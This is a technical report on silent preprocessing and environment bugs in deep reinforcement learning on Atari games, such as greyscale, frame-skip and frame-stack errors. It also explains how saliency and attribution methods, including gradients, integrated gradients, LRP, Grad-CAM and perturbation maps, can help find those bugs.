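# Using saliency and attribution maps to find bugs outside the network in deep reinforcement learning

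## The path from the game screen to the network, and the bugs that arise on it

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The trained system, or agent, receives an array of numbers describing its surroundings, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. Training adjusts the network so that its later choices earn more reward. Ordinary program code between the surroundings and the network shrinks and recolours images, stacks them, passes on rewards and decides when a game is over. A mistake in this code can produce an agent that plays badly, or one that plays well for an unintended reason, even though the network works as designed.

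Attribution methods are one way to look for such mistakes. They score each element of the network's input by its influence on a chosen output, and a saliency map shows those scores as an image. Suppose the map for a Pong-playing agent is blank where the ball should be. The network may never have learned to use the ball, or the code that runs before the network may have erased the ball from the image. To tell which, a developer has to know what that code does to the image and what tends to go wrong with it.

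### Agents, policies and value functions

The usual test bed for this work is the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that runs dozens of Atari 2600 games for an agent to play. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how the agent and the program interact. At each step the agent chooses a joystick direction and whether to press the button. It then receives a reward, typically the change in the score, and an observation, the array of numbers it uses to choose its next action. An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game, which often comes when the player loses the last life.

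A policy gives the probability of each action in a given situation. A value function estimates the reward still to come. One common form, the action-value function, does so for each action separately:

$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$

Here $s$ is the situation at time $t$, $a$ the action, $R$ the rewards that follow, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A deep Q-network (DQN) approximates this function with three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and a further layer that combines those patterns. The network outputs one number per action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes moves at random to explore.

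Training moves the number for the action just taken towards a target, $R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a \tilde{q}(S_{t+1}, a)$, where $\tilde{q}$ is a second copy of the network that the training code updates less often. When an episode ends, the target is just $R_{t+1}$, because no further reward can follow. The target therefore depends on the reward, the next observation and the end-of-episode signal, and an error in any of them changes what the network learns to predict. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another widely used algorithm, trains a policy directly, alongside a value function, and depends on the same inputs.

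### From a colour screen to a stack of four frames

The raw screen is a 210 by 160 pixel RGB image, as Farama's *Seaquest* documentation specifies for that game. The console draws 60 of these frames a second. Hardly any agent works on them directly, and the standard pipeline reduces them as follows.

| Step | Array after the step | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen | 210 × 160 × 3, whole numbers from 0 to 255 | 100,800 |
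| Frame skip of four, last two frames kept | two arrays of 210 × 160 × 3 | 201,600 |
| Maximum over the two frames | 210 × 160 × 3 | 100,800 |
| Greyscale | 210 × 160 | 33,600 |
| Resizing | 84 × 84 | 7,056 |
| Scaling | 84 × 84, fractions from 0 to 1 | 7,056 |
| Frame stack | 84 × 84 × 4 | 28,224 |

With frame skipping, the game repeats the chosen action for several frames before the agent chooses again. Machado and colleagues give four and five frames as the common settings. At four, the agent makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60, which speeds up the program and simplifies the learning problem.

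The maximum over two frames compensates for a quirk of the hardware. Televisions of the 1970s glowed for a moment after the beam had passed, so programmers could draw an object on every other frame and the player would still see it steadily. Taking the larger of the two values at each pixel puts objects from both frames into one image. (Some pipelines average the colours instead.)

Greyscale and resizing save computation. The usual greyscale formula adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue, roughly matching the sensitivity of the human eye. Scaling divides the pixel values by 255, because networks train more easily on small input values. Many programs save memory by storing the pixels as whole numbers and dividing only when they pass them to the network.

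The frame stack combines the latest processed frame with the three before it. A single image of a ball shows its position but not its direction. The four images are four screen frames apart and together span a fifth of a second, so a network can work out motion from them.

Programmers usually write these steps as wrappers, pieces of code placed around an environment that change its observations, rewards, actions or episode endings. Wrappers can be nested, so each one works on the output of the one inside it, and their order matters. Terry, Black and Hari (2020), in *SuperSuit*, called wrappers ubiquitous and said that the lack of a library with sound versions of all the popular ones caused unnecessary bugs. They wrote such a library, but it later turned out to have a silent bug in which information from a reset overwrote the previous episode's last observation.

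### What can go wrong at each step

A non-network bug is a mistake in the preprocessing, frame stacking, wrappers, reward or environment, rather than in the network's layers or training code. A mistake here means that the program does something the developer didn't intend. A frame skip of five is a bug if the developer meant four, but if the developer chose five, it is a design decision, though it may be a poor one. Some of these mistakes have been documented in published cases. Others can be inferred from the arithmetic of the pipeline, but how often developers make them is unknown.

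The best-known case of a bug in the colour weights concerns Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, picks up divers, and dodges or shoots enemy submarines and sharks. OpenAI (2017) described it when releasing Baselines, a set of reference implementations of reinforcement learning algorithms. Its DQN was doing badly on Seaquest, and when the developers looked at the processed images, they found no fish in them. They had set the coefficient for green wrongly in the greyscale conversion. When they adjusted the colour values, the fish reappeared.

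Looking at the agent's observations was enough to find this bug, without an attribution map. OpenAI afterwards pointed to a function in Gym, its library of environments, that lets a researcher play a game while seeing the observations an agent would get. The account gives neither the faulty coefficient nor the scores before and after the repair, so it is hard to judge how much harm the bug did.

One wrong weight in the conversion to greyscale can make an object disappear, because an object is visible in a grey image only if its weighted sum of red, green and blue differs from the background's. For example, the usual weights turn a hypothetical background of (0, 0, 150) and object of (0, 100, 50) into grey values of 17 and 64. If the green weight falls from 0.587 to 0.114, both become 17 and the object disappears, though the rest of the program still runs correctly. The correct weights also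 give some pairs of colours the same grey, as must any formula that turns three colour values into one.

**Cropping and resizing.** An older variant of the pipeline shrinks the screen to 110 by 84 and then crops it to 84 by 84, which removes 26 rows. This does no harm if those rows show only the score, but the same crop will hide anything important that another game shows there. Resizing can also lose information, though the risk is smaller. Each pixel of the small image covers two and a half rows and almost two columns of the screen, so a shot one pixel wide may fade or disappear, depending on how the resizing routine combines neighbouring pixels.

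**Frame skip is applied twice** when a developer adds a frame-skipping wrapper to an environment that already skips frames. A forum user noted that OpenAI's Gym version of Space Invaders drew its frame skip at random from two, three and four. If the wrapper then skips four, each action lasts between 8 and 16 frames. When both skip four, each action lasts 16 frames, which leaves fewer than four decisions a second, and the frame stack covers 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2. The wrapper's maximum over two frames also breaks, because it now compares frames four apart instead of adjacent ones. A moving object then appears twice in the image, and an object drawn on alternate frames may be missing from both frames.

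**Blinking objects.** Without the maximum step, any even frame skip does similar damage, because the agent receives only odd frames or only even ones and misses any object drawn only on the others. With a skip of three, the object would at least appear in every second observation. Space Invaders has lasers that blink, and the same user reported a test of them in the forum thread *Invisible lasers in Space Invaders under frame_skip=4*. In version 0.4.4 of the Arcade Learning Environment with a frame skip of four, the lasers were missing from the game window on the developer's monitor but present in the array returned to the agent. This is one person's test of an old version, but it is a useful counterpart to Seaquest, where the raw screen had the fish and the agent's array did not. The game window is therefore poor evidence of whether an object is present in the agent's observation or missing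 from it.

Frames in the stack can be duplicated, carried over from the previous episode or put in reverse order. These mistakes are harder to spot by eye than errors within a single frame, because each frame may look perfect by itself. If the program stores four references to one array and overwrites that array at every step, all four frames are the same and the motion disappears. If it doesn't empty the stack at a reset, the first three observations of a new episode contain frames from the previous one. Because an episode may have thousands of observations, this hardly changes the average score.

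Even correct programs disagree about these first observations. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found that Stable Baselines3 fills the missing places in the stack with copies of a frame, while Dopamine, Google's library, fills them with zeros. Neither is wrong. But an agent trained with one and tested with the other starts every game from an input of a kind it has never met. (Hundal and colleagues did not isolate the effect of this difference, and thought that a difference in the exploration schedule mattered more for the learning curves they were comparing.)

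Reversing the order of the frames harms the network if it happens after training, for example when someone loads the network into another program. An approaching ball then appears to recede. If the order is reversed in both training and play, a network trained from scratch loses nothing, because its first layer can learn the same weights in the opposite order.

**Axes swapped.** Much the same holds for height and width. Because the image is square, a transposed picture passes every size check, and a network with square filters can learn from it as well as from an upright one. A worse error can occur when code moves the four frames from the last axis of the array to the first, where some libraries expect them. The correct operation is a transpose. A reshape keeps the numbers in their order in memory and only relabels the axes, so the result has the right shape but scrambled content. Each of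 the four supposed frames then holds just 21 of the picture's 84 rows, with pixels from all four moments interleaved.

**Scaling, and differences between training and evaluation.** Dividing pixel values by 255 twice leaves no input above 0.004. Converting the scaled values back to whole numbers turns everything except pure white into black. The agent learns badly if such an error is present in both training and evaluation, but if it is only in the evaluation script, a good network receives inputs unlike any in its training, and the developer may conclude that training failed.

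**Reward and episode endings.** Many agents replace each reward with its sign (−1, 0 or 1) so that the same training parameters suit games with very different scores. If a developer reads the agent's score after this replacement, a 500-point hit counts the same as a 10-point one. Training episodes can end either when the game is over or each time a life is lost, and Machado and colleagues recommend the first. If a wrapper that ends the episode at each lost life is left in place during evaluation, the score of a single life would be reported as the score of a whole game.

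An unnoticed difference in the environment's default episode length can make one algorithm look better than another. Hundal and colleagues compared implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games and found significant differences among the three best in nine games. One of the three, the original Baselines implementation, ran on Gym, which by default let episodes last longer than 108,000 frames, or half an hour of play. The other two ran on Gymnasium, Gym's successor, which ended episodes at 108,000 frames. In Atlantis the Baselines agents averaged about 2,088,000 points, and the others 881,000 and 946,000. Setting the limit to 108,000 frames lowered the Baselines average to 848,000 in Atlantis and raised it from −13.4 to −3.0 in Double Dunk. The episode limit accounted for the differences in three of the nine games, and those in the other six remained unexplained.

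### Why these bugs stay silent

None of this raises an error message. The arrays have the right shape and type, the rewards are numbers, and the training loop runs to the end. The agent also usually learns something. A Seaquest agent that can't see the fish can still avoid whatever else is visible, and it still scores points when a torpedo happens to hit. Its score rises, and the developer sees a somewhat disappointing learning curve, as many correct programs produce on a hard game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that what looks like slow learning may come from an input that is out of date, misaligned or badly scaled.

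OpenAI observed that a developer who tunes the training parameters before removing the bugs will probably settle on values that compensate for them. The score then improves, which removes the developer's reason to keep looking for the bugs.

OpenAI also looked at ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms and found that six had subtle bugs, which a community member had discovered and the author had confirmed. Ten programs are a small sample, and most of the bugs OpenAI mentions are not outside the network. One program ignored gradients on some examples, and another implemented a type of convolution incorrectly. A third reported scores higher than the true ones, which is an error outside the network. The figure supports the claim that published, widely used code can run for a long time with a bug in it, but it is weak evidence of how often the bug is in the observation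 code.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the learning curve reveals faults in the data passed between the environment and the training program. They trained PPO on four simulated control tasks and replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, with the previous step's values or with those of a neighbouring environment. They also invented or suppressed episode endings. When they corrupted up to a tenth of the values, a check that required a minimum improvement in score caught at most one faulty run in ten. When every value was wrong, it still caught only between 33% and 48% of faulty runs.

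One of their conditions comes close to a frame-stack bug. On Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, they gave the agent the previous step's observation at every step. All three runs passed the improvement test, and only one had a final score that stood out from those of ten healthy runs. In another condition, they set every reward to zero. The training log then showed a return of 0, the best possible result on Pendulum, while the agents' actual scores were between −1196 and −1639.

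In the same experiment, 723 of the 728 corrupted runs that passed both tests of the learning curve produced agents that performed about as well as healthy ones in a clean environment. Many silent faults go unnoticed because they do little harm to the final policy. It is unclear how far this carries over to Atari, since the observations in the experiment's tasks are short lists of numbers and the rewards come at every step. Gou and Lu warn that results might differ for images or for tasks with rare rewards.

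### What surveys of faults count

It would help to know what share of the bugs in reinforcement learning programs lies in the environment or observation code. Several groups have classified reported faults, but their taxonomies mostly give the share of fault types that lies there, not the share of faults.

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) examined 761 questions and issue reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub and found 27 faults of 11 types. Three of the types concern interaction with the environment: failing to advance it, missing the end of an episode, and failing to reset or close it. In a survey of 19 practitioners, 37% had encountered the first, 58% the second and 63% the third, while 89% had encountered a lack of exploration.

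No type in this list would cover the missing fish, largely because of the sorting rules. Nikanjam and colleagues set aside common programming errors. When they merged their list with an older one for neural networks in general, they also removed the categories for training data, including preprocessing, reasoning that an agent gathers its own data. One practitioner in the survey mentioned an observation bug, a wrong data type when storing the environment's state, but the researchers filed it under generic coding problems. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, built their diagnostic tool on this taxonomy and also left out generic programming faults.

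In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used a larger collection, 2,787 posts, focused on developers who work with existing libraries, and identified 48 types of fault. About a third of the types involve the environment or the reward. Roughly seven concern environment setup, including wrong end-of-episode flags, badly scaled features and an unsuitable frame skip. About eight more concern the reward function, including one in which the program normalises observations before it applies a wrapper to the reward. Most of these environment and reward faults are poor choices of setting, and only a few are code that does something other than its author intended.

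In *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023) sorted 870 relevant Stack Overflow posts into categories, including one each for observations, environments and rewards. The posts are questions rather than confirmed faults. For example, one developer in the observation category asked why a larger noughts-and-crosses board used up all of a computer's memory.

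The most recent list, by Gou and Lu, is the shortest and the closest to the subject of this report. It covers nine silent faults found in practice at the boundary between environment and training program. In two of them, in the libraries RLlib and Tianshou, agents did not get the rewards they had earned. Another fault converted continuous actions to whole numbers, one was the overwritten observation in SuperSuit, and one made agents train on the padding after their deaths. The remaining four corrupted only the record of the run. In Gymnasium 1.3, for instance, the statistics under one setting for restarting episodes omitted the first reward of every episode after an environment's first. Version 1.4 fixed this. Gou and Lu found some of the nine while building their own software and took others from public bug reports, so the list doesn't show how common such faults are. Only one of the nine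 altered an observation, and none involved image processing.

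## How attribution maps are computed for an agent

An attribution map covers a single decision by the agent, unlike a learning curve, which summarizes thousands. It assigns a score to each number in the observation, which makes 28,224 scores for the usual frame stack.

A program can compute an attribution map by working backwards through the network with calculus, or by altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes. In both cases the developer must first choose which output to explain, and different outputs of the same network can give very different maps.

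### The choice of output

With a DQN the developer chooses among the action values. Agents trained with PPO have both a policy and a value function, known in this pairing as the actor and the critic. The actor produces a logit for each action, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability:

$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$. The critic produces a single number for the present situation.

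An action value combines how good the situation is, whatever the agent does, with how much better or worse that action is than the others. The first part can be far larger. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports that in a trained Seaquest agent, the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of the situation was about 15. A map of the best action's value will therefore probably look much like a map of any other action's value, and may show little about why the agent chose that action.

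Their own network separates the two parts. It has one stream of layers for the state value $V$ and another for the advantage $A$ of each action, and combines them as

$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \left(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} A(s,b)\right)$

where $n$ is the number of actions. Wang and colleagues drew a gradient map for each stream in the racing game Enduro. The map of the value stream highlighted the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The map of the advantage stream was faint when the road ahead was empty and bright when a car was directly in front. A developer who saw only the advantage map for the empty road might suspect that the image was not reaching the network, when in fact the choice of action hardly mattered at that moment.

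An ordinary DQN has no separate streams, but the developer can subtract the mean of all the action values from the chosen action's value, or explain the difference between two action values. Either way, anything common to all the action values cancels out. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) recommends deciding in advance whether to analyse the value of the situation or the choice of action, because methods that do well on one may do badly on the other.

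For an actor there is a similar choice between logits and probabilities. The derivative of a probability with respect to an input element $x_i$ is

$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial x_i} = \pi(a)\left(\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i} - \sum_b \pi(b)\frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x_i}\right)$

If the agent is almost certain of its action, $\pi(a)$ is close to 1 and the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, so the map fades even if the logits depend strongly on the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul et al., 2018) used logits because they gave sharper maps. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit map can highlight something that has no effect on the policy. The difference between two logits avoids both problems because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two actions' probabilities.

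The critic's value needs its own map. Greydanus and colleagues drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red on the same frame, and found that their most salient regions generally differed a good deal. Because the critic learns to predict reward, its map is the natural one to check first when the reward is suspected to be wrong.

### The plain gradient

The simplest map uses the derivative of the chosen output $y$ with respect to each input element:

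$g_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$

If $g_i$ is 2, raising pixel $i$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. Training relies on the same kind of calculation. A forward pass computes the output from the input, and a backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to find how the output depends on each weight. To compute a saliency map, the program keeps the weights fixed and continues the backward pass to the input, so each map takes one forward and one backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced maps of this kind for image classifiers and drew the absolute value $|g_i|$ at each pixel.

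The derivative describes the network only near the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of how this can mislead. It uses the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard network component, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the input gets no score, although changing the input to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

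Gradient maps also tend to be speckled. Greydanus and colleagues suggest a reason: a change in the direction of the gradient is usually not one that the game could produce. It might brighten one pixel of the sky and darken its neighbour. The network's response to such a change is a fact about the network, but it may have little to do with balls and paddles. (SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the input.)

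### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures by discarding part of the signal on its way back. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced it for image classifiers. The change affects only the ReLUs. Let $x$ be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass. The plain gradient passes on

$R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0]$

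where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guided backpropagation passes on

$R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$

Guided backpropagation masks any unit with a negative value in either the forward or the backward pass, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Suppose four units have inputs of 2, −1, 3 and 1 in the forward pass and receive signals of 0.5, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2 in the backward pass. The gradient passes on 0.5, 0, −0.6 and 0.2. Guided backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.2, so it also masks the third unit, which lowers the output.

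The resulting numbers are no longer derivatives of the output, so they can't be read as rates of change. They can still be negative at the pixels, because the backward pass applies the first layer's filters after the last ReLU, and those filters may have negative weights. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared several methods on Breakout and Seaquest agents and found these maps the most stable from frame to frame. But a clean map is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule discards signals whether or not they matter to the decision.

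### Sensitivity and contribution

"Influence" can mean two different things, and a calculation with two pixels is enough to separate them. Let the output be

$y = 4x_1 + x_2$

and let the present pixel values be $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, so that $y = 1.3$. The derivatives are 4 and 1. A small change to the first pixel would move the output four times as far as the same change to the second. This is the sensitivity of the output to each pixel. But the first pixel now adds only $4 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ to the output, while the second adds $1 \times 0.9 = 0.9$. These are their contributions, and they put the pixels in the opposite order.

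In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight and the weight times the pixel's value are both reasonable measures of the pixel's importance. Simonyan and colleagues say that the size of the weights defines importance. Sundararajan and colleagues note that practitioners routinely look at weight times value when they debug linear models.

Sensitivity and contribution differ most for a pixel whose value is zero. If $x_1$ were 0, its contribution would be 0 but its sensitivity would still be 4. A gradient map can therefore be bright at an empty spot where a ball would matter if it appeared. A contribution map with a black baseline must be dark wherever the screen is black, whatever the network has learned.

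A pixel's contribution also depends on the baseline input, which is the reference image it is measured against, and is undefined without one. The figures 0.4 and 0.9 are for a black baseline. With a uniform grey baseline of 0.5, the contributions are $4 \times (0.1 - 0.5) = -1.6$ and $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. The first pixel now lowers the output because it is darker than the grey.

### Methods that measure contribution

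Gradient times input carries the calculation over to a deep network:

$c_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$

It takes no more compute than the gradient but, like the gradient, fails wherever the function is flat. In the ReLU example above, it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between the baseline $x'$ and the actual input $x$:

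$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$

With a black baseline, the program fades the observation in from black and records the gradient along the way. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the increase in the output.

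The scores sum to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Developers can use this property to check the calculation. A program approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference. If the total is further off, the calculation needs more steps.

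Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the pixels. For $y = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the two inputs could be switched on, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients follows the straight path from baseline to input, which they argued is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it uses other sets of axioms to single out the method.

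Choosing a baseline is awkward for an agent. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model gives a score near zero. That works for a classifier, which should find no object in a black image, but an agent has no observation that should naturally score near zero. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a higher value to a completely altered observation than to the real one. If the altered observation were the baseline, the attributions would then have to add up to a negative number.

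A developer can choose the baseline to isolate one aspect of the observation. For example, a baseline made of four copies of the newest frame contains the positions of all objects but no motion. Every pixel of the newest frame scores zero, and the scores in the three older frames add up to the effect of their differences from the newest frame. This follows from the formula, but it is not a standard procedure, and training may never have included a motionless stack.

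Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value itself and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share, or relevance, to the units below in proportion to what they fed into it. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ above, the basic rule is

$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$

If a unit has relevance 6 and received inputs of 2 and 1 from two other units, it passes relevance of 4 and 2 back to them. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the bias terms (constants added in each unit) absorb. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 3 and −2.9, a relevance of 6 splits into 180 and −174. Practical versions therefore add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative inputs differently.

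In a network of ReLUs without bias terms, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Much of the practical difference between the two methods therefore comes from LRP's refined rules, so a developer who reports an LRP map should say which rules they used. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on how the computation is split across layers.

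Relevances are additive, so a program can total them over an object. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) do this with LRP in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They take the units of the last hidden layer that carry 90% of the relevance, make an input map for each, sum it over the pixels of each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average over 50 observations. This gives one number per object instead of a collection of heat maps, which makes it possible to compare agents or stages of training. But someone has to label the objects first, and the totals leave out any relevance that falls outside them.

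### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer instead of going down to the pixels. Such a layer produces a set of feature maps, each recording where in the image one filter has found its pattern. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of positions in it. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average of the gradient over all positions:

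$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and drops the negative values:

$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$

Finally, the program enlarges the result to the size of the frame. The averaging removes much of the speckle, but also some real differences. If a pattern raises the output on the left of the screen and lowers it on the right, the two effects can cancel in $\alpha_k$.

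A Grad-CAM map has the same resolution as the convolutional layer it is computed from. In the usual Atari network, which Wang and colleagues also used, the three convolutional layers reduce an 84 by 84 image to 20 by 20, then 9 by 9, then 7 by 7 positions. When the last layer's map is enlarged to the size of the image, each position covers 12 by 12 pixels, and its value depends on an area of 36 by 36. This map is too coarse to show whether the network responds to a small ball or to the paddle beside it. Rosynski and colleagues got their best results from the first layer. They also tried guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, but found it unstable because a zero in either map makes the product zero.

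### One map for each frame

With four stacked frames, the gradient array has the same shape as the input, 84 by 84 by 4, as do the arrays from guided backpropagation, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. A program can split each array into four maps, one per frame. It should lay each map over its own frame, because a moving ball is in a different place in each frame, and a correct score for an older frame would look misplaced on the newest one. The four maps also need a common colour scale. If the program scales each map to its own maximum, a frame with almost no influence looks as bright as the others.

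Many programs merge the frames instead, often by accident. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute gradient over the three colour channels as each pixel's value, which is sensible for a photograph. When the same code is applied to a frame stack, it treats the four frames as colour channels and merges them. Rosynski and colleagues showed the scores for the last frame unless they stated otherwise, so a fault confined to the older frames might not have appeared in most of their pictures.

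Adding the maps loses even more when the scores have signs. Suppose the network detects motion at one pixel by comparing two frames:

$y = 3(x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})$

If the gradient at a pixel is +3 in the new frame and −3 in the old one, the sum is 0, and the merged map is blank where the network detects motion. Rosynski and colleagues warn of this cancellation when averaging guided gradients over the input frames. Adding absolute values avoids the cancellation and gives 6, but a network with a weight of 6 on the new frame and 0 on the old one would also give 6 without using motion.

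Grad-CAM cannot produce a separate map for each frame. Each filter in the first layer spans all four frames and sums over them, so even the first feature maps have no frame axis. Rosynski and colleagues found that in Breakout the map showed earlier positions as well as the current one. However, the map does not show which frame a bright patch comes from.

### Covering and blurring parts of the input

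A developer who has no access to the network's layers can alter the input and run the network again. Researchers call such a deliberate change a perturbation. The simplest method, occlusion, slides a black or grey square across the observation $I$ and records how far the chosen output falls:

$S = q(I) - q(I')$

Here $I'$ is the observation with the square in place. In the two-pixel example, setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 0.4 and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it by 0.9. So for a linear function, covering with black gives the same contributions as before. But a deep network can also respond to the square itself, which adds new edges and colour to the observation. In a game with rectangular paddles and bricks, the network may respond to a grey square as if it were another object.

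Greydanus and colleagues use a local blur to reduce this problem. For a frame $I_t$ and a position $(i,j)$ the altered frame is

$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. $A(I_t)$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The mask $M(i,j)$ is an array of numbers between 0 and 1 that follows a Gaussian centred on $(i,j)$, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Near the centre, the altered frame is almost entirely the blurred copy, and far away it is the original. If the mask peaks at 1, the blurred copy makes up 61% of the mixture 5 pixels from the centre and 14% at 10 pixels. When the mask lies over the ball in Pong, the ball becomes a faint smudge and its position is less certain.

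The score of the position is half the squared change in the logits, added up over all actions:

$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(z_a - z'_a\right)^2$

where $z'_a$ are the logits for the altered frame. For the critic, the score is half the squared change in its value. Take an agent with two actions whose logits move from (2.0, 1.0) to (1.5, 1.4) when the program blurs some position. The changes are −0.5 and +0.4, their squares are 0.25 and 0.16, and half the sum is 0.205. The probability of the first action falls from 73% to 52%. Squaring removes the sign, so the score alone doesn't reveal whether the blurred area had favoured the action or counted against it.

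Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, rather than for every pixel, and enlarged the result. Their frames were 80 by 80 pixels, so each map takes 256 forward passes (16 × 16 positions), plus one for the unaltered frame. A video of a 2,000-frame episode takes about half a million passes. The passes are independent, so a graphics card can run many at once.

Blurring an area of uniform colour doesn't change it, so the area scores exactly zero. A blur map therefore can't show that the network would respond to an object if one appeared there. A contribution map has the same limitation in black areas.

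For a frame stack, the developer must also decide which frames to alter. Greydanus and colleagues' agents received one frame at a time and stored information about the past in a recurrent layer, a kind of memory inside the network, so they blurred only the current frame and left the stored information intact. Blurring the same place in all four frames of a stack gives one map of the combined effect. Blurring one frame at a time gives four maps but takes four times the computation, and the altered stacks are stranger, since an object may vanish for a moment and return. A stationary object may also get low scores in every frame, because the other three still show it clearly.

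### SARFA and the chosen action

The score of Greydanus and colleagues combines the changes in every action's logit. If blurring had raised both logits in the example by 0.45, the score would have been 0.2025, almost the same as before, although the agent's probabilities would not have changed. SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), introduced in *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), avoids this by isolating the effect on the action the agent chose. The paper illustrates the problem with a chess position. Removing the white queen makes every move worse, so older methods mark the queen as important even for a move in which it plays no part. They also mark a certain black pawn, because removing it makes a different move more attractive.

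SARFA needs only the action values before and after a perturbation, which can be a blur, a covered patch or a missing chess piece. The first step turns the values into shares with a softmax and measures how much the chosen action $\hat{a}$ loses:

$\Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a}), \qquad P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$

A change that affects all actions equally leaves $\Delta p$ at zero, which takes care of the queen. The second step leaves out the chosen action, applies the softmax to the remaining ones to get a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how much this has changed. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

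$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\left(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\right)}$

$K$ is 1 if the other actions keep their relative standing and approaches 0 if the perturbation reshuffles them. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$

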